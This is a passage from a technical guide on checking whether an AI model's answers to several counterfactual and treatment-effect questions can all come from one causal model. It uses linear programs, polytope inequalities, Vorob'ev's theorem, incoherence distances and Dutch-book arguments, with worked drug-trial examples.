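*b* = (*x* + *y* − *z*)/2

*c* = (*y* + *z* − *x*)/2

*n* = 1 − (*x* + *y* + *z*)/2

Because no share can be negative, the first three lines imply that no answer can exceed the sum of the other two. These conditions are called triangle inequalities because the distances between three points obey the same rule. The last line implies that the three answers add up to at most 2, since a patient's outcome can differ on at most two of the three pairs.

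Answers that meet these four conditions are always jointly coherent. If all four shares are non-negative, we can split each row of the table equally between its two response types, so that half of the patients recover on every treatment, as in the trial. The conditions exclude two thirds of all possible lists of answers.

One causal model cannot produce the answers 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, because *b* would have to be −0.35. If a patient's outcome differs between A and C, it must also differ between A and B or between B and C. Each of those two differences occurs in only 10 per cent of patients, so A and C can differ in at most 20 per cent. Three answers of 0.8 satisfy all the triangle inequalities but are also impossible, because they add up to 2.4, which is above the limit of 2.

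A tester who compared the answers two at a time would miss both failures, because any pair of values for *x* and *y* is compatible with some value of *z*. Given *x* and *y*, *z* can lie anywhere from the difference between them up to the smaller of *x* + *y* and 2 − *x* − *y*.

### Larger groups

Checking every group of three isn't always enough either. For example, if half of the patients again recover on each of five treatments, the AI model might answer that, for each of the ten pairs, 65 per cent of patients would have different outcomes on the two treatments. A patient who recovers on *k* of the five treatments has different outcomes on *k*(5 − *k*) pairs, which is at most six of the ten. The average answer therefore can't exceed 60 per cent if one causal model produced all ten.

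If we drop any one treatment, the conflict disappears. A patient who recovers on exactly two of the remaining four treatments has different outcomes on four of the six pairs. If almost all patients are like this, with equal numbers recovering on each possible pair, then outcomes can differ for 65 per cent of patients on every pair. The tester could therefore check every set of two, three or four treatments without finding the error.

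Each response type divides the treatments into those that work for the patient and those that don't. A pair of treatments is marked 1 if exactly one of them works and 0 otherwise. Three treatments give four possible lists, in the order *x*, *y*, *z*: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A population is a mixture of response types, so its answers are a weighted average of these lists. The set of all such averages is called the cut polytope, a flat-faced solid with the lists as its corners. For three treatments it is a tetrahedron, and its four faces correspond to the four inequalities.

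The correlation polytope likewise contains the sets of answers that can all be true together, but for questions about what share would recover on each treatment and what share would recover on both treatments of each pair. We can convert one kind of answer into the other. If *p* and *q* are the recovery rates of two treatments and *r* is the share who would recover on both, then *p* + *q* − 2*r* is the share whose outcome differs between the two treatments.

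The two polytopes are also the same shape if we add one imaginary treatment on which nobody recovers. The share of patients whose outcomes differ between A and the imaginary treatment is A's recovery rate, so the triangle inequalities also apply to trials where the rates aren't 50 per cent. In the original drug trial, with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the share of patients whose outcome depends on the drug, helped plus harmed, must be between 0.2 and 1.

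When every recovery rate is 50 per cent, the triangle inequalities and the limit of 2 for each group of three are enough to test the answers for three or four treatments. Five or more treatments require further inequalities, such as the limit on the ten pairs above, and the number of inequalities soon becomes unmanageable. A computer can instead search the response types directly, since there are only 32 for five treatments and 1,024 for ten.

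### When agreement on the overlaps is enough

Vorob'ev worked out in 1962 which patterns of questions can hide a conflict of this kind. Suppose we have several overlapping groups of variables and a complete probability distribution for each group, and any two of these distributions agree on the variables they share. If the groups are acyclic, a single distribution over all the variables that matches every group's distribution always exists. If they are not, some distributions that agree on every overlap have no joint distribution. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) discusses this theorem alongside a matching result about databases.

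Graham reduction shows whether the groups are acyclic. It repeatedly deletes any variable that belongs to only one group and any group that lies inside another. If everything disappears, the groups are acyclic. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014) uses this procedure on groups of physical measurements.

In the three-treatment example, the variables are a patient's outcomes on A, B and C. Each answer determines the full joint distribution of outcomes for one pair of treatments. If outcomes on A and B differ for a share *x* of all patients, then *x*/2 of all patients recover only on A, *x*/2 recover only on B, and the rest divide equally between recovering on both and on neither. Any two pairs share one treatment, and both distributions give that treatment a recovery rate of 50 per cent, so the answers always agree on the overlaps.

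The pairs AB and BC are acyclic. A belongs to only one group, so we delete it. What remains of the first group is B alone, which lies inside BC, so we delete that too, and then B and C disappear because each belongs to a single group. The joint distribution is easy to construct:

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B).

This assigns each patient an outcome on C by looking only at the outcome on B. If *x* and *y* are both 0.1, then *z* is 0.18, within its permitted range of 0 to 0.2. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) proves the general acyclic case by adding groups one at a time. Other joint distributions also fit the two pairs, but Atserias and Kolaitis show that this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least structure beyond what the pairs require.

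If we add the pair AC, Graham reduction can't start because every treatment belongs to two groups and no group lies inside another. The theorem then guarantees that some set of answers will fail, such as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9.

A loop of four treatments is also cyclic. Suppose the AI model's answers are that no patient's outcome would differ between A and B, B and C, or C and D, but that every patient's would differ between D and A. Any three of these answers could be true together, but not all four. Atserias and Kolaitis obtain the same pattern from their construction and identify it as the Popescu–Rohrlich box, a standard example in quantum theory.

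In physics, results with no joint distribution needn't be a mistake. Bell's theorem concerns measurements on pairs of particles whose results agree on every overlap but still have no joint distribution, and physicists conclude that the results aren't all fixed in advance by some local cause. The AI model's answers can't be defended this way. An SCM gives every patient an outcome on every treatment, so no SCM could produce answers that have no joint distribution.

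Checking groups of any fixed size can miss an inconsistency in the full set. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) points to the pivotal case in Vorob'ev's proof, in which every group of variables except the full set has a distribution and all these distributions agree with one another, but they may still have no joint distribution. Gresele and colleagues pose a similar problem for causal models, where two models that each fit their own data may not merge into one.

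For questions about pairs, the tester can apply the theorem by drawing a dot for each treatment and a line for each pair in the list. If the lines don't form a closed loop, no admissible answers can conflict. Six treatments can have up to five such questions without a loop, but a sixth question always closes one. Barbosa emphasises that the theorem depends only on the structure of the groups, not on the probabilities, so the tester can apply it before seeing any data.

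A tester could wrongly apply the version of the theorem in *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) to a triangle of questions about pairs. That version covers chordal graphs, in which every loop of four or more dots has a shortcut, and a triangle is chordal. But it also assumes that we have a complete distribution for every fully connected group, including A, B and C together, and questions about pairs don't supply one.

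Ratios can form loops too. Leaving the trial data aside, suppose an AI model compares response types two at a time. In its answers, patients who always recover outnumber those the drug helps two to one, those it helps outnumber those it harms two to one, and those it harms outnumber those who always recover two to one. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three would make the share who always recover eight times itself. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) proves a general result of this kind about people's beliefs. If the overlaps between those beliefs form a loop with a hole in it, people can agree on every overlap and still have no common starting belief that could produce all their views.

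### Ranges that are sharp only one at a time

Numerical outcomes allow conflicts that are harder to see. In a trial of a drug that lowers blood pressure, for example, the fall in pressure might follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points in both arms, with an average fall 5 points larger in the drug arm. A patient's gain is the extra fall that the drug causes in that patient. For any threshold, we can ask what share of patients gain at most that many points.

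Formulas known as Makarov bounds give the sharp range for each such question. Firpo and Ridder (2007), in *Bounding the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, work them out for two normal curves of equal width. With the invented numbers, the share of patients who gain at most *y* points, for any *y* of 5 or more, lies between

2Φ((*y* − 5)/20) − 1 and 1,

where Φ(*u*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *u*. The lower end is about 4 per cent for a threshold of 6 points and 68 per cent for a threshold of 25.

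Suppose the AI model's answers are that 5 per cent of patients gain at most 6 points and that 70 per cent gain at most 25. Each answer is admissible on its own, but together they contradict the trial, which found an average gain of 5 points. They imply that 30 per cent of patients gain more than 25 points and another 65 per cent gain more than 6, so only the remaining 5 per cent can bring the average down. Those patients would lose at most about 36 points on average, which would happen if they had the smallest 5 per cent of falls with the drug and the largest 5 per cent without it. Even then, the average gain over all patients would be at least 9.6 points.

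Firpo and Ridder (2019), in *Partial identification of the treatment effect distribution and its functionals*, confirm that this is a general problem. The Makarov bounds are sharp at any single threshold, but they are "pointwise, but not uniformly sharp". According to the abstract of *Bounds on functionals of the distribution treatment effects*, a working paper on the same result, the region the bounds allow can already be narrowed when one looks at two thresholds together. The 2007 draft shows how large the error can be. If the AI model gave the lowest permitted answer at every threshold, its answers would describe a population with an average gain of about 21 points. (The draft also claims that knowing the average narrows the range at a single threshold, but the published abstract says those ranges are already sharp. The two normal curves fix the average, so knowing it adds nothing.)

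Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, call a bound uniformly sharp if one joint distribution reaches it at every threshold. They call it pointwise best-possible if nobody can improve it at any threshold, though a different distribution may be needed each time. Distributions may also approach a best-possible bound without reaching it, as they point out. In the blood-pressure example, the lower bound for a threshold of exactly 5 points is zero. No population can reach it, because if everyone gained more than 5 points, the average would be more than 5. Zhang and Richardson also show that a widely used version of the bounds is too wide for outcomes that come in steps, such as scores on a rating scale.

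*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) argues that pointwise bounds are enough for many practical purposes. That is reasonable for a single question, but a tester with several thresholds needs the joint set. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) still described the full set of possible treatment-effect distributions as an open problem. The tester can avoid this difficulty by recording the outcome in a limited number of levels, because there are then finitely many response types and the linear program gives the exact joint set.

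### Choosing the list

An identity such as PNS = 0.3 PN + 0.3 PS is good for catching careless answers, because any deviation breaks it, but an AI model can pass by calculating PNS from its answers for PN and PS. Asking for PNS doesn't restrict those two answers either, because every admissible pair has a value of PNS that satisfies the identity. Rounding can also break the identity. If PN is 0.4 and PS is 0.9, PNS should be 0.39, so an answer of 0.4 fails.

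Inequalities allow a wider range of answers than identities do, so more wrong answers pass. But an AI model is less likely to tailor its answers to them unless it uses a single model of the patients or searches for one. Few people would notice that 65 per cent is possible for six pairs of treatments but too high for ten. A sensible list includes one or two identities, which are easy to check, and uses most of its questions for inequalities that link three or more answers.

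To check whether two questions are related, the tester can write both in terms of response types and the treatment each patient took, then look for shared unknowns. PN and PS share none, so they can't conflict. Questions that share unknowns may still not constrain each other. For example, the answers about A and B and about B and C both include the patients for whom B differs from both A and C, yet any two answers are compatible. A more reliable method is to fix the other answers at plausible values and recompute the range of the remaining one. Fixing *x* and *y* at 0.1 narrows the range of *z* from the whole interval to between 0 and 0.2, whereas fixing PN at any admissible value leaves the range of PS unchanged.

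Answers about larger groups of treatments can conflict even when the groups don't form a loop. Suppose we add a fourth treatment, D, to the earlier example in which each treatment has a 50 per cent recovery rate. The AI model's first answer is that half of all patients would recover whichever of A, B or C they took. Its second is that half would recover on A and on D but not on B. Each answer is admissible on its own, but under the first, everyone who recovers on A would also recover on B, and under the second, none of them would. The groups ABC and ABD are acyclic, but Vorob'ev's theorem doesn't rule out a conflict here because the answers disagree about the pair they share, A and B. The trial fixes the recovery rate on each treatment but not how many patients would recover on both of two treatments, so the answers to two questions that share at least two treatments can conflict without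 a third question.

The list should also include the question whose answer someone will act on. Suppose treatment A has failed and a doctor must choose between B and C. With recovery rates of 50 per cent, the chance that B works for a patient on whom A failed is exactly *x*, and the chance that C does is *z*. If an AI model answers 0.1 for *x* and 0.9 for *z*, its answers favour C. But if it also answers 0.1 for *y*, the three answers conflict. If *x* and *y* are the correct ones, the chance that C works for this patient is at most 20 per cent, so the doctor has a reason to distrust the recommendation. Three questions about treatments the doctor isn't considering could expose an error just as well, but that error might have no bearing on this patient.

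## Test whether one causal model fits all the answers

The linear program that finds the range of one answer can also test a whole list of answers. The tester adds the AI model's answers as extra equations and checks whether any solution remains. A solution is a causal model that fits the data and gives every answer on the list.

1. Set up the unknown shares and the data equations as for a single range. Split the response types by treatment taken if there are survey data or if a question concerns people who chose their own treatment.
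2. Check that the data equations have a solution on their own. If they don't, the AI model's answers can't be tested against them.
3. Write each answer as an equation in the same shares.
4. Ask a solver for shares that satisfy all the equations, with none below zero.

Suppose the AI model's answers are 0.9 for the probability of necessity (PN), 0.8 for the probability of sufficiency (PS) and 0.25 for the share helped (PNS). Each answer on its own is consistent with the trial and the first survey.

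PN and PS are shares of particular groups, so step 3 converts them into shares of all patients. In the survey, 30 per cent of patients took the drug and recovered, so a PN of 0.9 means that 27 per cent of all patients recovered because of the drug. Another 30 per cent went without the drug and did not recover, so a PS of 0.8 means that 24 per cent of all patients did not recover but would have done so with the drug.

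In the table below, each row is one equation. The shares marked 1 must add up to the total on the right.

| | Always, took it | Helped, took it | Harmed, took it | Never, took it | Always, did not | Helped, did not | Harmed, did not | Never, did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: took it, recovered | 1 | 1 | | | | | | | 0.3 |
| Survey: took it, did not recover | | | 1 | 1 | | | | | 0.2 |
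| Survey: untreated, recovered | | | | | 1 | | 1 | | 0.2 |
| Survey: untreated, did not recover | | | | | | 1 | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Trial: recovery with the drug | 1 | 1 | | | 1 | 1 | | | 0.6 |
| Trial: recovery without it | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | 0.4 |
| Answer: PN | | 1 | | | | | | | 0.27 |
| Answer: PS | | | | | | 1 | | | 0.24 |
| Answer: PNS | | 1 | | | | 1 | | | 0.25 |

The PN and PS rows together mark the same two shares as the PNS row, so the total for PNS would have to be 0.51. The program therefore has no solution.

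### Groups whose size the data don't give

The conversion was easy because the survey gives the size of both groups. In the three-treatment trial, a tester might ask what share of the patients who would recover on both A and B would also recover on C. The trial doesn't show how many would recover on both A and B. If the answer is 0.7, the equation is

P(recover on A, B and C) = 0.7 × P(recover on A and B).

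Both sides are sums of unknown shares, so the program is still linear. Rossetto and Antonucci handle the related problem of bounding a conditional answer, which is a ratio of two sums. They rescale the unknowns to make that problem a linear program too.

However, the equation also holds if nobody would recover on both A and B, because both sides are then zero. A solver could therefore make any answer pass by choosing a population in which A works only for patients on whom B fails. Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability*, treat a conditional probability as undefined when the group it describes has probability zero. The tester can get the same effect by requiring the group to have some minimum size, such as 1 per cent of patients.

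### A pass comes with a causal model

If the AI model had answered 0.51 for PNS, the program would have exactly one solution. As percentages of all patients, the shares would be:

| Response type | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 3 | 6 |
| Helped | 27 | 24 |
| Harmed | 17 | 14 |
| Never recovers | 3 | 6 |

You can turn this table into an SCM by giving the model one unobserved factor with eight states, one for each cell, and using the percentages as the states' probabilities. A patient's state determines which treatment the patient takes and what would happen on either treatment. Rossetto and Antonucci prove that a solution can always be turned into an SCM this way. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) uses the same method for models with more variables, in which the value of one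 hidden variable selects the function that produces each observed variable.

The solution can contain quantities the tester didn't ask about. These three answers imply that the drug harms 31 per cent of patients, which might matter to someone told only that it helps 51 per cent. The 31 per cent figure is certain here because there is only one solution. Usually there are many, and the solver returns one more or less arbitrarily, so the tester should keep the answers in the program and compute the smallest and largest possible share of patients harmed.

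### A failure comes with a reason

When a linear program has no solution, duality guarantees that we can weight its equations and add them up to get a contradiction. In the resulting equation, no share has a negative coefficient, but the total is negative. Shares can't be negative, so no population fits. In the drug example, the weights are 1 for the PNS row and −1 for each of the PN and PS rows. All the shares cancel, leaving 0 = −0.26.

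These weights are a certificate that a person can check without trusting the solver. In the three-treatment example, the AI model's answers are 0.1 for A and B, 0.1 for B and C, and 0.9 for A and C, and the solver's weights are 1, 1 and −1. If a patient would have the same outcome under A and C but a different one under B, the first two pairs differ and the third doesn't, so the weighted sum is 2. For every other response type it is 0. The average over any population therefore can't be negative, but the AI model's answers give 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7.

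The tester doesn't need to know the relevant inequality in advance, because the program finds it. When the answer was 65 per cent for all ten pairs of five treatments, every check on three or four treatments passed. The program still found the conflict and returned the rule that the ten probabilities can't add up to more than 6. Here they add up to 6.5. The rule can be checked by hand by going through 32 response types, though this is tedious.

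A certificate doesn't show which answer is wrong, but the tester may be able to narrow it down by dropping each answer in turn and running the program again. In the drug example, the program has a solution if we drop the PNS answer, but not if we drop only PN or only PS. If PNS were 0.25, *s* and *t* would add up to 0.25. Neither can be below 0.1, so neither could exceed 0.15, and PN and PS could each be at most 0.5. So either the AI model's PNS answer is wrong, or its PN and PS answers are both wrong.

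### How far the answers are from coherent

When the required PNS is 0.51, answers of 0.50 and 0.25 get the same plain verdict, but their incoherence distances differ. The incoherence distance is the smallest *d* such that changing each answer by at most *d* can make the list jointly coherent. To find it, the tester keeps the data equations exact but replaces each answer's equation with two inequalities, which let the causal model's value differ from the answer by up to *d* in either direction. The tester then uses the solver to minimize *d*.

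For the drug, PNS must equal 0.3 PN + 0.3 PS, and the gap between the two sides is 0.26. Lowering PN and PS by *d* each closes the gap by 0.6*d*, and raising PNS by *d* closes it by another *d*. So

*d* = 0.26 / 1.6 = 0.1625.

The nearest coherent list is 0.7375 for PN, 0.6375 for PS and 0.4125 for PNS. It needs the smallest changes, but there is no reason to think it is likely to be true. If PNS had been 0.50, the distance would have been 0.00625.

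The same division works for any certificate. Dividing its violation by the total size of its weights on the answers gives a lower bound on the list's distance from coherence, and the best certificate gives the exact distance. For the answers 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.7/3, or about 0.23. For the ten answers of 0.65, it is 0.5/10, or 0.05, and lowering every answer by that amount, to 0.6, makes the list coherent.

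The distance depends on how the tester words the questions. Instead of PN and PS, the tester could have asked what share of all patients took the drug and recovered because of it, and what share didn't take it but would have recovered because of it. Answers of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.25 would be equivalent to the original answers, but their distance would be 0.26/3, or about 0.087. Distances for two AI models are therefore comparable only if both models answered the same list of questions.

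If the data don't determine the size of a group, the program multiplies *d* by an unknown share and is no longer linear. The tester can then set *d* to a trial value, check whether a solution exists, and repeat, each time halving the interval that contains the smallest workable value.

### The same test as a set of bets

In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied the closely related problem of whether one probability distribution could produce all the probabilities someone states for several events. His answer, set out in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), is that such a distribution exists if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book, a set of bets at the stated probabilities that wins money whatever happens.

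If the probabilities come from one distribution, every bet at those odds has an expected profit of zero under it, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every case would have a positive expected profit, so none exists. Conversely, if no distribution fits, then by duality the weights in the certificate give the amount the bettor should stake on each event to win in every case.

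Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure, which they apply to language models' forecasts of stock returns. They divide the possible outcomes into atoms, the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in atom *j* and 0 otherwise, let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be the stake on it. A bet costs *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and pays *b*ᵢ if the event happens, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The measure is

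max over stakes with Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over atoms *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ],

or the largest profit the bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the incoherence distance. Their proof imagines an opponent who picks the outcome to hurt the bettor. The opponent does no better by picking a distribution over atoms than by picking the worst single atom, because an average can't be lower than its lowest part. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent has to choose the distribution first. The bettor's best reply is then to put the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its probability under that distribution, which earns exactly that gap. So the opponent picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the distance to the nearest coherent list.

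In one of their examples, a language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one band, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next band up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each single band and sells a third of a unit of the combined band makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

For counterfactual answers, response types take the place of atoms. Nobody observes a patient's response type, so a bet that the drug would help that patient can never be settled. We have to imagine a bookmaker who can see the type, but the calculation doesn't depend on the bet being paid.

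The nearest coherent list must also match the trial data, so the bettor may also place bets of any size at the trial's rates. Only stakes on the AI model's answers count towards the limit of one unit. Here is a Dutch book against the first pair of answers, that the drug helped 30 per cent of patients and harmed 30 per cent. Each bet concerns one patient drawn at random.

| Bet | Cash now | If always recovers | If helped | If harmed | If never recovers |
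|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy half a unit of "helped" at 0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell half a unit of "harmed" at 0.3 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sell half a unit of "recovers with the drug" at 0.6 | +0.30 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy half a unit of "recovers without it" at 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments cancel for every response type, so the bettor keeps 0.10. The incoherence distance is also 0.10, because the nearest coherent answers are 40 per cent helped and 20 per cent harmed.

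Andrews and Sarkar's proof covers unconditional events, and the equality can fail for questions like PN. A natural bet on PN is called off and the money returned unless the patient took the drug and recovered. With bets of this kind on the answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, the guaranteed profit is about 0.087 per unit staked instead of 0.1625, because the bet on PN goes ahead for only 30 per cent of patients. This profit matches the distance for the version where all three answers were shares of all patients.

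Andrews stresses that de Finetti's theorem is an "if and only if", so once a list of answers has passed, no further check of those answers can show that they are incoherent. The linear program is both sound and complete for a fixed list of answers. Fluri and colleagues had to choose between the two because they wanted rules that hold on every possible input. A new question can still expose a conflict, though. Adding events never lowers Andrews and Sarkar's measure, as they point out, and adding answers never lowers the distance here. PN and PS alone have a distance of zero, and adding the PNS answer raises it to 0.1625.

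### When the list of response types gets long

With one yes/no cause, there are four response types. With *m* yes/no causes, a type specifies the outcome for each of the 2ᵐ combinations of causes, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵐ types. That is 16 for two causes, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. A solver can handle 65,536 unknowns without much trouble, but five causes give about 4.3 billion.

The 16 types for two causes are enough to combine studies that never measured the same patients. Gresele and colleagues give an example, retold here with invented details. Half of all patients recover if they take a pill, and half recover if they don't, so the pill could change the outcome for none of them, all of them, or any share in between. In a separate study, 60 per cent of patients carry a certain gene, and nobody without it recovers. No study records both the pill and the gene, but we assume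 that taking the pill has nothing to do with having the gene and that no hidden factor affects either of them as well as recovery.

The 40 per cent without the gene never recover, with or without the pill. Because the recovery rate is 50 per cent both with and without the pill, the share who always recover must equal the share who never do, so it is also at least 40 per cent. The pill could therefore matter for at most 20 per cent of patients. An AI model that answers 50 per cent passes when the program includes only the pill study and fails when it includes both studies. However, the second study can only catch answers that overstate the pill's influence. Gresele and colleagues prove that, with two yes/no causes and no hidden common causes, a second study never rules out the answer that gives a cause the least influence on individual outcomes.

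The program is often smaller than the full list of types suggests. Rossetto and Antonucci's method of merging types also works for a joint test, provided the merged types agree on every question in the list. With only the survey and our three questions, merging reduces the eight unknown shares to six. For example, among patients who took the drug and did not recover, those it harmed can be merged with those who would not have recovered either way. Adding the trial separates these two groups again, because only the harmed patients count towards recovery without the drug.

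If merging isn't enough, a standard technique called column generation avoids writing out all the types. The solver starts with a small selection of types and finds the smallest distance they allow. The software then uses the solver's certificate to search for a missing type that would reduce the distance. It adds that type and solves again, repeating until no missing type would help.

If the tester stops early, the reported distance may be too large, because the missing types could only have lowered it, and a coherent list may appear to fail. If the tester leaves out equations instead, any list that fails would also fail with all of them included, but some bad lists will pass. For a tester who wants every reported failure to be real, leaving out equations is safer than leaving out types.

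### How hard the test is in the worst case

Computer scientists call this kind of problem satisfiability. The task is to decide whether any model makes every statement in a given set of statements about probabilities true. Bläser and colleagues trace its study to Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, who proved that the problem is NP-complete when the statements involve only sums of probabilities. This means anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

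Solutions can be quick to check even though a distribution over 30 yes/no variables has about a billion entries. If any distribution satisfies the statements, then one with few non-zero entries also does. In our linear program, the number of response types with a non-zero share never has to exceed the number of equations. So if a list is coherent and the program has 20 equations, a population with at most 20 response types is enough to prove it, even if there are billions of possible types.

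Failures can be harder to verify. The certificate is short, with one weight for each equation, but checking it means confirming that no response type gets a negative total. With billions of types, that may be as hard as the original problem.

Counterfactuals do not make the problem harder in this sense. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) compares statements about plain probabilities, interventions and counterfactuals. If the statements can add probabilities but not multiply them, the problem is NP-complete for all three kinds. If they can also multiply probabilities, the problem for all three is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Ganian and colleagues show that multiplication makes the problem this hard even when the statements concern a single variable with many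 values.

Compact notation can make the problem much harder. In *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality*, van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz (2023) introduced a new complexity class for the problem in languages that can express the usual probabilistic and causal calculations. These languages include a summation sign, which lets a short formula stand for exponentially many terms. With this notation, the three kinds of statement are also no longer equally hard. Bläser and colleagues report that, without multiplication, the counterfactual version is harder than the other two unless some complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. They also show that specifying the causal diagram never makes the worst case easier, because one permitted diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables and rules nothing out.

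These results concern the worst case, so a tester can't infer much from them about ten questions on one drug. For small cases like that, Ganian and colleagues show that when the statements involve only sums, the difficulty comes from the number of variables and the number of values each can take. If both are small and fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the length of the list. A tester can therefore add many questions about the same few variables without adding much running time, but each extra variable may add a lot.

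They also found a faster method for plain probability statements that link the variables in a tree-like pattern. Their program gives each small group of variables its own distribution and requires neighbouring groups' distributions to match on the variables they share, much as in Vorob'ev's theorem. The method doesn't extend to causal statements in general, but it works for questions about one outcome under many treatments, because the outcome under each treatment can serve as an ordinary variable.

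### Independence assumptions

So far, the joint set has been convex, meaning that if two lists are coherent, so is every list on the straight line between them, including their average. Assuming that hidden factors are independent can make the set non-convex, just as it left a gap in the range in the two-fault example.

Suppose there are two drugs for unrelated conditions. In trials of each, 60 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 40 per cent without it. The tester assumes that the hidden factors behind the two recoveries are independent and asks the AI model what share of patients would benefit from the first drug, from the second, and from both. Under this assumption, the third answer must be the product of the first two.

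| | First drug | Second drug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| List 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Lists 1 and 2 are both coherent, but their average isn't, because independence requires 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A half-and-half mix of the two populations gives the averages, but the drugs' effects are no longer independent. If the first drug helps a patient, that patient probably comes from the second population, so the second drug is more likely to help too.

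An independence assumption doesn't always cause this problem. In the pill and gene example, the constraints stay linear because one share in each product is known from the data. In the polynomial programs of Zhang and colleagues, both shares can be unknown.

Testers might ask the same questions several times and average the answers. Andrews and Sarkar note that this can't make things worse on their measure, because the distance of the average list is never more than the average of the distances. But with independent hidden factors, averaging two coherent lists can produce an incoherent one. Simple certificates also stop working, because any linear inequality that holds for lists 1 and 2 also holds for the list halfway between them. No weighted sum of the answers can therefore show that the averaged list is incoherent.

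A tester can deal with this by running the linear program first, without the independence assumption. If the list fails there, it fails with the assumption too. If it passes, the tester adds the assumption and solves the harder polynomial program. The answers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.20 pass the first stage and fail the second, so they are ruled out only if the two hidden factors are independent. If general health affects recovery from both conditions, 0.20 may well be the right answer.

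## Collect the answers and allow for noise

A list of answers can fail the test because the tester asked for the wrong kind of number, worded two questions differently, or mistook a rounding error for a contradiction.

### Ask for an average, not a worst case

Suppose a tester asks a cautious adviser about the drug trial with recovery rates of 60 and 40 per cent. To avoid overselling the drug, the adviser answers each question with the least favourable value the trial allows, which gives 20 per cent helped and 40 per cent harmed. Each answer is admissible on its own, but no single causal model could produce both, because the share helped has to exceed the share harmed by 20 points. The incoherence distance is 0.20, twice the distance for the original answers of 30 per cent each.

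Giving the midpoint of each range can fail too. Without any data, the share of patients in each of the four response types could be anything from 0 to 1. An adviser who always picks the midpoint answers 0.5 four times, and the shares add up to 2 instead of 1. With the trial data, the midpoints are 0.4 for the share helped and 0.2 for each of the other three types, which do add up to 1. This happens because the trial leaves only one free number, and all four shares reach the middle of their ranges at the same value of that number. With more free numbers, the midpoints may not be consistent with each other.

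The tester can prevent both false alarms by specifying what the number should mean. An adviser who is unsure which causal model is right should average the answers of all the models that seem possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones. That average is coherent as long as the joint set is convex. The set may not be convex if the tester assumes independent hidden factors or asks about groups whose size the data don't give.

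Medians and most likely values do not offer this protection. Suppose an adviser has no data and believes that all patients share one response type, with each of the four types equally likely. Each type's share is then 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The average share is 0.25 for each type, and the four averages add up to 1. The median and the most likely value are both 0 for each type, so if the adviser reported either, the four answers would add up to 0.

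Another option is to ask for ranges. Each answer then becomes two inequalities in the linear program, and the list passes if some causal model gives a value inside every range. The cautious adviser could answer 20 to 60 per cent helped and 0 to 40 per cent harmed, which is exactly right. Narrower ranges can still conflict. If the answers were 20 to 30 per cent helped and 20 to 40 per cent harmed, no model would fit, because the drug can harm at most 10 per cent of patients if it helps at most 30. But an adviser can always pass by giving wide enough ranges. Asking for both a range and an average is better, because the adviser can express caution in the range while the test uses the average.

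### One session or several

Incoherence depends heavily on whether the AI model has its other answers in context. The most detailed evidence comes from Andrews and Sarkar, who collected 365,100 probabilities from 15 language models. Their questions concerned 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date between August and December 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's last 60 daily returns, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four bands, with edges at −1, 0 and 1. These bands can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and the language model gave a probability for each. In the main experiment, they asked each question in a separate session, as if each came from a different user.

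About 95 per cent of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. In the main experiment its average incoherence distance was 0.0021. The distance was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can't explain these distances, because it moved each answer by at most 0.00005.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the distance fell almost to zero. Asking about an event and its complement in the same prompt also reduced it, but pairing events that had little logical connection increased it. Asking questions together therefore seems to help only when their answers have clear implications for one another.

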